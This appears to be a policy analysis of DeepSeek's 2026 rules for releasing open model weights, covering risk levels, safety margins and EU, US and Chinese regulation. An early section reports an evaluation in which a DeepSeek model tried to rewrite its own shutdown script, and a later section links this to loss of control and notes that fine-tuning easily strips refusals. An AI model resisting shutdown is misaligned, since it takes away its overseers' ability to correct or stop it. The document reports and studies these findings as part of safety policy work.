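A red line marks an outcome that a developer treats as unacceptable. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

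TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a level separately for each area instead of using a model's overall ranking. This matters because a model that trails in mathematics and writing could still lead in hacking. DeepSeek also makes separate decisions about hosting a model and publishing it. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, notes that a model approved for DeepSeek's own website may never become available for download, though the policy does not name any model that DeepSeek plans to withhold.

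Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that run on its servers. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that in a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

Switching off those filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so the test shows what an ordinary downloader would get without modifying the model. DeepSeek would have to modify the model as OpenAI did with gpt-oss to find out what a skilled attacker could get.

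According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report, DeepSeek tests not only a model's capabilities but also its tendencies and how well measures to reduce risk work. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to illustrate the difference between capabilities and tendencies, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. This distinction is useful for judging accidents and loss of control, but less useful for judging misuse, because someone who holds the weights can train the model to behave differently.

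The policy uses relative levels to determine how closely DeepSeek examines a model, and absolute red lines to determine whether it can publish a model that has reached L3. At L1, however, the release decision depends mostly on comparison with other models. If another company publishes a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker model as L1 and release it under standard procedures. That release might add little risk, but only because the other company had already published a model it should not have.

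The level can also depend on which models DeepSeek uses for comparison and how it tests them. Closed models may refuse hacking tasks, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when SaferAI tested it. If DeepSeek counts refusals as failures, it will underestimate the closed models and its own model will reach L3 sooner, which errs on the side of caution. If it counts refusals by the strongest open-weight model as success at stopping misuse, and does not remove them, it will underestimate that model too and may put its own in L2 when it belongs in L1. DeepSeek could avoid most of this confusion by removing refusals from both its own model and the strongest open-weight model before comparing them.

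### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues do not classify a model by its rank among competitors. They ask reviewers to judge four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment: where and under what rules people will use the model, and who can oversee them. With public weights, this could be anything from a hospital to a criminal's laptop.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including misusers, human error, and faults in the model itself.
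- Enabling capability: what the model makes possible without additional safeguards. For public weights, this means what a well-resourced group could get out of the model after modifying it.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good computer security or checks on DNA orders.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much society can absorb. The model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount. Two equally capable models can therefore get different verdicts if security companies have fixed many more flaws by the time the second one is ready.

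Tse and colleagues would set a lower capability threshold for models with public weights than for hosted models, because public weights reach more people who would misuse them and leave the developer with fewer controls. A level of hacking ability that is tolerable behind filters and identity checks may be too high for a model that anyone can download. They expect the threshold for open models could rise over time if the people who use them get better at finding and fixing problems.

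The reviewers then place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have stripped of safeguards or trained for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems through the available channels |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with measures by the developer and the hosting platforms | Restrict or stage the release, for instance by giving vetted researchers access or by offering an API while evaluation of the weights continues |
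| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

A green model must also be acceptable when modified, which is a stricter requirement than passing a test with the service's filters switched off. The yellow zone gives the developer an option besides publishing or withholding the model. The framework gives Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Because Z.ai helped write the rules it would apply to its own models, outsiders should pay particular attention to where it draws the line between yellow and green.

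Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the dimensions, and they reject a separate test for each. Reviewers can therefore consider facts that a formula would miss, but two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones.

Resilience is an especially hard criterion to apply to a model that anyone can download. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but public weights become available in every country at once. A criminal in a country with excellent computer security can attack a hospital in a country with very little. The developer would have to consider where victims are likely to be, including the least protected places, not only the country where it releases the model.

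Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations also want more than two options. In *Beyond the Binary* they propose a tiered approach in which a developer may share a model more openly only after rigorously assessing the risks and showing that the model is safe enough.

### One model under four rules

Suppose the model that solves 55 of 100 hacking tasks falls between the best open-weight model, which solves 50, and the best closed model, which solves 70. The new model is weaker than the best open one in biology, manipulation and loss of control. It can carry out a simulated attack that would take an expert 20 hours, but not one that would take a team of experts a month. A few hours of fine-tuning removes its refusals.

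The fourth rule in the comparison uses a simplified form of Meta's measure of difficulty. Under this rule, a developer may not publish the weights of a model that can do hacking work that would take an expert team a month. The rule does not fully describe how Meta makes its decisions.

| Rule | Decision today | After a rival publishes an open model that solves 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's levels | L2 in cyber. The weights need an analysis against the red lines and the committee's approval | L1. The weights need only the standard safety assessment |
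| Tse and colleagues' zones | Probably yellow, because the refusals come off easily and the model is better at hacking than any open one | Possibly green, if reviewers judge the added risk again and find it broadly acceptable |
| The Centre for Future Generations' tiers | No publication until the developer has demonstrated safety | The same burden of proof, though the developer can point to the smaller added risk |
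| A limit at a month of expert work | Publication allowed | Publication allowed |

The absolute limit is the most lenient rule here because the model is well below it. If the model could complete the month-long attack, the limit would block publication both before and after the rival's release. DeepSeek's level would still fall from L2 to L1, since its levels depend only on the comparison. Whether an absolute threshold is stricter than a relative one therefore depends on what the model can do. Unlike an absolute threshold, a relative one allows a rival's release to change DeepSeek's level without anyone learning anything new about DeepSeek's model.

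The lower level is reasonable here because DeepSeek's weaker model adds little once the rival's weights are public. It is much harder to justify when the rival's model is closed. Suppose DeepSeek's model solved 72 tasks, which would put it at L3, and a month later another company released a closed model that solved 80. DeepSeek's model would drop to L2 and no longer need a documented margin of safety. But releasing its weights would be about as dangerous as before, because misusers could reach the closed model only through its provider's safeguards, while DeepSeek's weights would give them nearly as much ability and let them remove any safeguards.

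Open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, so this could happen often. A developer with an L3 model might only have to wait for the next closed release to face an easier process. The developer could prevent this by keeping the stricter level it first assigned until reviewers find a reason to lower it other than a closed rival's progress. It should also record which models it compared and when, because "L2" means little without that information.

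The comparison can also make the rules stricter. DeepSeek often competes for the lead among open-weight developers, so its new model may be compared with its own previous one. Any new model that is even slightly better at hacking would then reach L2.

### How large must a margin of safety be?

DeepSeek's policy permits publication at L3 only with a margin of safety, which Exame explains as the gap between the risk remaining after protective measures and the level the company considers unacceptable. DeepSeek has not quantified this margin, and its red lines are not numerical either. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, quotes the policy as saying that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an international discussion that is only beginning.

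Even if the red line were a number, the margin would have to allow for sampling error and better-funded attackers. Suppose experts consider a model too dangerous to publish if it can solve 80% of a certain class of attack tasks. In testing, a modified version solves 30 of 50 such tasks, or 60%, so the margin seems to be 20 points. But with only 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so the true rate could be as high as 74%. If a better-funded attacker could add another 10 points, the model might reach 84% and cross the line.

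With 400 tasks and the same score, the margin of error would fall to about 5 points. The highest plausible score would then be about 75%, including the attacker's extra 10 points. The developer can therefore get a larger safety margin by testing more, without changing the model. But more tasks would not reduce the 10 points, which are a guess about what someone else might achieve. The developer can base that guess on how much its own team gained from each new method of attack, and should make it larger if the gains were still growing when the team stopped.

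Public weights need a larger margin than a hosted model, because it has to allow for years of better tools and cheaper training.

A margin on a test also doesn't measure the margin in risk, since a model that scores 60% might get past a bottleneck that stops one that scores 95%. For red lines of this kind, the developer has to explain in words which necessary step the modified model cannot do, how hard testers tried to get it to do that step, and why someone misusing the model could not easily make up for what it lacks.

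### How should developers combine risk areas?

DeepSeek bases the decision on the area with the most worrying result. If a model reaches L3 in hacking, a low level in biology does not relax the conditions for publishing its weights. Averaging the levels would be far worse, because low levels in three areas could mask a dangerous ability in the fourth.

Judging a model only by its worst area can understate the overall risk. Suppose reviewers think a model has a 5% chance of being past the red line in each of the four areas, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it is past the red line in at least one area is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). A company that would accept 5% but not 19% needs a limit on the combined chance as well as on the chance in each area.

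Risks in one area can also worsen risks in another. A model with moderate hacking skills and a tendency to resist shutdown could be more dangerous than its level in either area suggests, since the hacking skills might help it get around controls. Testers who work on one area at a time could miss this, so the people responsible for each area should at least review all the results together before the committee votes.

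Developers disagree about which areas belong in the decision. DeepSeek includes loss of control. Tse and colleagues adopt red lines for it but do not count it among the risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights increase it compared with closed models. The shutdown tests are some evidence that open weights do increase it, since the provider's filters seem to have reduced the behaviour and would not be included with downloaded weights. Because the tests measure behaviour in a test setting and not actual harm, they support keeping the area under review more than setting a strict limit.

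### How should benefits count?

DeepSeek considers how open weights help defenders, who can run a model on their own systems and build new safety tools with it. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefit. They admit that organisations with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model.

The developer should measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. In the worked example, the new model solves five more hacking tasks than the best open one. If the developer counts only those five tasks as added risk, it should count only what defenders gain from them as added benefit. Comparing this small added risk with everything open-weight models do for defenders would be misleading.

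When counting the benefits of publishing the model, the developer should also leave out whatever defenders could get through vetted access. Publication adds value only for teams that cannot send their data to the developer, cannot get approval, or need to modify the model.

Tse and colleagues' framework also makes it easy to count defensive uses twice, because they appear both among the benefits of openness and under societal resilience, where they raise the amount of risk that society can absorb. A developer could cite the same defenders to argue for a higher threshold and then to argue that the benefits justify the remaining risk, but it should count them only once.

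Benefits matter most in the yellow zone, where a clear benefit that requires access to the model's weights is a good reason to choose a more open channel. In the red zone, the developer has already called the risk unacceptable. If a large enough benefit could justify an exception, the red zone would just be a yellow zone that requires a larger benefit. In the green zone, the risk is low enough that the developer does not need to prove a benefit.

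### What if the tests are inconclusive?

Under DeepSeek's policy, the consequences of uncertainty depend on the model's level. At L3, the company may not publish the weights unless its analysis confirms a margin of safety, so an unclear result prevents publication. An L1 model can be released after the standard assessment, so weak or noisy tests are more likely to let it through. A mistaken comparison with other models can therefore have serious consequences if it puts a model at the wrong level.

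Sometimes the developer can resolve the doubt by testing for longer. This is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, on average, is greater than what users lose during the delay. Suppose there is a 5% chance that publishing a model would do $2 billion of added harm, and a three-month test would detect the danger 70% of the time. The test would prevent $70 million of harm on average (0.05 × 0.7 × $2 billion). If the delay costs users $10 million a month, they lose $30 million in total, so the test is worth doing. If the chance of serious harm were 1%, the test would prevent only $14 million of harm on average, which is less than the delay would cost.

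This calculation ignores false alarms and the price of the test, and its most important number, the chance of serious harm, is again a matter of judgement. Still, it shows why the developer should keep the model available on a hosted service during testing. Users then lose less by waiting, so a longer test is easier to justify.

The developer can also change what it releases. 凤凰网科技 reports that if DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities. The developer would have to test the reduced version again after fine-tuning.

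### Can outsiders check the decision?

DeepSeek's relative levels are easier to check than its margins. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the new model and the best older open model on the same tasks. If the new model does much better at hacking, it belonged in L2 or higher. The check comes too late to stop the release, but it would expose a developer that regularly set levels too low.

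A margin of safety at L3 is much harder to verify, because DeepSeek keeps the record inside the company. The policy promises that each model card will describe the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing, but according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, it does not promise a full analysis of the margins. Readers would learn that the company found the margin sufficient, but not how large it was or what the company compared it with.

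DeepSeek's recent history shows why an internal record is not enough. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* relied on an unnamed source even to report that the company ran such tests. The documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025, did not mention any pre-release safety tests, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that outsiders could not know whether the company had skipped them or kept them private. Publishing a policy is an improvement because people can then ask whether DeepSeek followed it, but the policy alone does not show whether it did.

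The ethics committee offers some protection inside the company. It has at least seven members, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the people who evaluate a model separate from those who manage its release. But most committee members work for a company that benefits from the release, and some of them help build or sell the product. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Requiring at least one outside expert to agree before an L3 release would be a stronger check than an optional invitation.

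程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek has already commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 independently, and that Concordia published the results on 25 November. A public outside evaluation is much better evidence than a sentence in a model card. However, Concordia also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek refers to and the framework it produced with Z.ai, so it knows the rules well but is poorly placed to notice anything they leave out. For an L3 model, a second reviewer who had no part in writing the red lines could read the confidential analysis before release. The reviewer could then publish the names of the comparison models, the date of the analysis, and whether they agreed that the margin was large enough, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

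## Who could make the rules consistent across developers and countries?

DeepSeek can change its release policy at any time, and no other developer has to follow that policy. Governments could hold all developers to the same rules, but the European Union, the United States and China treat open-weight models very differently. EU law imposes testing duties on the most capable models, whether or not people can download them. The US government has left open-weight models out of its testing programme, and China's main text on AI risk is non-binding guidance.

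### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and meet certain conditions. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a risk of widespread harm from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

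Developers of these models have to evaluate them, look for weaknesses through simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text by one of the vice-chairs. Following the Code helps a developer show that it complies with the law but is not conclusive proof.

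Much of the Code suits open-weight models. Testers must try to bring out a model's full ability, for instance through fine-tuning, and must be at least as skilled as the people who misuse the model in the developer's risk scenarios. They must also check whether safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks. The tests must cover the risks of weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

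The developer writes the scenarios, so it also decides who misuses the model in them. The Code gives figures for only one kind of attacker, an outside group that might try to steal a model. The figures describe about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer no longer has to guard against this group once it publishes the model's weights.

Developers also set their own risk thresholds, so two companies could both follow the Code and still have different thresholds. The thresholds must be measurable and include a safety margin to account for weak testing and for safeguards that people get around.

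Some of the Code's remedies work only for hosted models. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable may have to "withdraw, or recall the model", which is impossible once people have downloaded it. The developer normally sends its safety report to the EU's AI Office by the day of release. If the office trusts the developer, it can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it first sends an interim version explaining why it is going ahead. For open weights, the office might therefore see the detailed test results only after the release can no longer be undone.

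### When is a model "similarly safe or safer"?

The Code lets developers skip some work, including outside evaluation of a given risk, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk.

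This comparison is stricter than the usual one with existing open models. To use a rival's model as the reference, a developer needs the weights and everything else needed to assess it fully. The weights alone would rarely be enough, because developers often keep details of training and safeguards private. A developer therefore can't justify a risky release simply by pointing to someone else's. It also shouldn't be able to use its own hosted model as the reference for a downloadable one, since removing the service's filters could materially raise the risk.

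If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. For published weights, those steps would come too late to change the release.

### Can the EU enforce its rules?

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which are not findings that a company broke the law. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about safety, security and outside evaluations, and one to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that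 Chinese companies also received requests, and in October the Commission was reviewing the answers.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had wanted an AI safety unit of 100 people. They assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5–15 developers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ mark within a few years.

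### The US leaves open weights out

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of advanced models. The government can access a model in the 30 days before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays US media reports, the programme covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability.

White House officials told AI companies at a private meeting on 4 August that the programme would not cover open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasises the exemption for Chinese models, while Xinhua emphasises the exemption for American ones and adds that open models could face review later if their abilities improve sharply. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check its exact scope.

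Officials have mostly defended open models in general rather than this exemption. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said such models have a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, the administration supports open models because they give start-ups a cheaper alternative to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These are good reasons to keep the burden of testing low, but they do little to justify leaving open models out of a voluntary programme, because developers cannot recall a model once they have published it.

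Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. He warns that a sufficiently capable open model could help people turn public information into biological weapons. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions". Both have commercial interests in the outcome, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and open models widen the market for Nvidia's chips.

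NIST's 2025 draft on misuse risk covers part of what the testing programme leaves out by specifying what a threat model should contain. But the draft is voluntary, and developers still decide which misusers to consider and how much risk to accept.

State law may apply to some open models. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that California's SB 53 counts computing used for retraining towards the total that brings a model under the law, which could affect a company that heavily retrains a downloaded model. The law's main disclosure duties begin when a developer deploys a model, and they don't set a common standard that models must pass.

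Since October, US proposals have focused more on where models come from than on how dangerous they are. In November the administration was considering making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Two Republican House committee chairs wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. An earlier bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. None of these proposals would specify which tests American developers should run before publishing their own weights.

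Congress may change course after the Democrats won both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand incident reporting, require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and override only state AI laws that are less strict.

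### China's guidance

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The framework lists risks and recommends measures to developers, service providers and users. Its most relevant warning for open-source developers is that flaws in a widely used model can spread to the models other people build from it. That is a good reason to test thoroughly before release, but the framework is not binding and leaves the decision to the developer. DeepSeek's policy is therefore more specific about when to publish weights than the national guidance is.

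China could also restrict the export of its most advanced weights. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) raises this possibility and argues that Chinese developers could be caught between European compliance rules and export limits at home. Such limits would keep some models from the public, but a government might impose them to protect a national advantage, regardless of the results of misuse tests.

| Official text | Test | Threat model | Threshold | Duty to report |
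|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Sets standards of quality, but developers choose the tests | Developers write the scenarios, and testers must match the misusers in them | Developers set their own, with a safety margin | Yes, to the AI Office |
| US voluntary testing | Open weights left out | Unpublished | Unpublished | None for open weights |
| NIST's draft | Recommends methods | Specifies the contents, but developers choose the misusers | Left to developers | Documentation recommended |
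| California's SB 53 | Left to developers | Left to developers | Left to developers | Yes |
| TC260's framework | No fixed test | General list of risks | No fixed limit for release | Recommendations only |

### International standards and audits

An international technical standard could allow a developer to run one set of tests for several governments, even if those governments accepted different levels of risk. The EU's Code already allows developers to rely on international standards where they cover the same matters as the Code.

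Political support for international rules is uneven. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, with signatures from 20 other countries and backing from the EU. The US government opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation. Negotiators could also take years to agree on a standard, so they would do better to leave the test questions to a technical body that can replace the questions as models improve.

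Another option is to audit how developers make decisions. ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, works this way in other industries. Auditors check whether a company has defined its procedures, follows them and corrects its mistakes, but they don't approve each product. For AI, auditors could check whether a developer wrote its threat model before testing, tested a modified version of the model, and gave somebody the power to stop the release. Countries could recognise each other's certificates without agreeing on a threshold.

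A company can follow a poor procedure perfectly, though, so governments would need to combine the audit with a few compulsory tests. The auditor would also need to be independent. The EU's Code defines independent evaluators as those who don't depend financially on the developer, a condition that is harder to meet if developers choose and pay their own auditors.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a regulator similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American brokers. AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. They know the technology and could update the tests quickly, which would answer Cairncross's complaint about slow regulation. But if companies with closed models dominated the body, they could write rules that burden competitors who publish weights. Open-weight developers with too much influence could set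 tests that their own models easily pass.

### Open releases in exchange for a safe harbour

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that use an antitrust safe harbour to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. Leading US companies want the safe harbour, which would protect them from competition law when they work together against threats such as model theft.

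The think tank argues that developers often choose Chinese models because American open releases are irregular and hard to plan around. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. Regular releases would give users more choice. The companies in the scheme would have to meet the same condition before each release, and they could also share information about attacks without fearing a lawsuit.

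A release schedule would put pressure on the evaluators. Suppose a company has promised to release a model by June, and a test in May gives a worrying result. If the company could lose its legal protection by missing the date, it would have a strong reason to dispute the test. The scheme would need to let companies miss a release date for safety reasons without penalty, but without letting them use safety as an excuse to publish nothing. The evaluators would still need a threshold, which antitrust law can't supply.

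The models would also have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that rivals could copy the company's best work. The think tank concedes that few models may meet all these conditions. As open models improve, there could be none in cyber or biology, since a model that competes with the best Chinese ones might be too dangerous to publish.

One of its arguments for American models is weaker than it looks. It cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. The difference matters to a business that runs the model as published, but much less for deliberate misuse of open weights, because someone who has the weights can remove an American model's refusals too.

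*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government instead promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that deliver open models meeting set criteria for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, so developers would have a reason to accept a common test even without a law. But it would be setting the safety criteria while also trying to win market share from China, and might be tempted to make them easy to meet.

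### Export controls

Export controls can limit a developer's access to the advanced chips it needs for training, before it has any weights to publish. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can work only at the right chokepoints. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on one such chokepoint, after Chinese developers had rented restricted chips through data centres abroad.

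These controls can slow a developer that refuses to cooperate, which neither an audit nor a safe harbour can do. But some chips get past them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Chip controls also slow careful and careless developers alike. A government could give developers a reason to run agreed safety tests by making access to computing depend on them, but the November rule was meant to close a loophole.

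Controls on models can easily restrict the wrong ones. In June the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to two of its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order restricted hosted models, which still had filters and account bans, while people could still download open ones. Huxiu cites a Financial Times report that the episode deeply affected how European companies think about relying on American suppliers, even though the government later withdrew the order. Some of those companies have since become more interested in Chinese open models.

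### A model published under the weakest rules

If one country allows a developer to publish a model that others would have blocked, people in every country can download it. The EU can fine the developer and order it to restrict access, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. A developer with no European customers also has less reason to fear a fine.

Governments have more influence over companies that use or host the model. Siemens, for example, has built Alibaba's Qwen models into some of its industrial software. A regulator could require companies like Siemens, and cloud services that offer downloaded models, to use only models with published test results. Developers would then have a commercial reason to run the tests. This wouldn't stop a criminal with a private copy, but it would make misuse harder for people who rely on others to run the model.

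The low price of open models makes such a rule harder to adopt. Huxiu reports that the company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. Businesses will resist giving up savings that large, so a rule for buyers is more likely to succeed if developers can meet it cheaply.

Regulators can test a foreign developer's model without the developer's cooperation once the weights are public. The EU's Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and has not sought special access from their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), citing Politico. The EU's cybersecurity agency is also testing several. Such tests make it harder for a developer to hide a dangerous ability by not disclosing it.

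### What can rules achieve if some developers stay outside?

Suppose five developers are about to release comparable models, and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing one that is too dangerous. The chance that at least one does is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If four of them adopt common rules that cut their own chance to 4%, the overall chance falls to 32% (1 − 0.96⁴ × 0.8), even though the fifth developer's chance stays at 20%. The rules help this much because the fifth developer will probably not publish a dangerous model.

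If the outsider is certain to publish one, common rules can only delay the harm, which still gives defenders some time to prepare.

Strict rules can also drive users to models from developers outside those rules. Hedlin argues that an American ban on open weights would worsen the risk, because Chinese models would spread further and the US would lose influence over their safety. He wants American developers to create safeguards that are hard to remove and share them with China, as the US once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. But people who misuse a model want to remove its safeguards, while the operators of a nuclear plant want its safety systems to work. Most attempts to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning have failed so far, so Hedlin's proposal is a reason to fund the research but doesn't yet justify relaxing the rules.

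Hedlin's argument about negotiation is stronger. If only China had advanced open models, an American proposal to restrict them would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. If both countries had such models, both would have something to give up, and each could download the other's models and check their abilities.

Members of a common scheme should also agree in advance what to do when an outsider publishes a dangerous model. They could test it within days, warn the companies whose software it can attack, and ask hosting services not to offer it. They would also have to decide whether a member may then publish a model of equal ability, and how the member must prove the two are equivalent.
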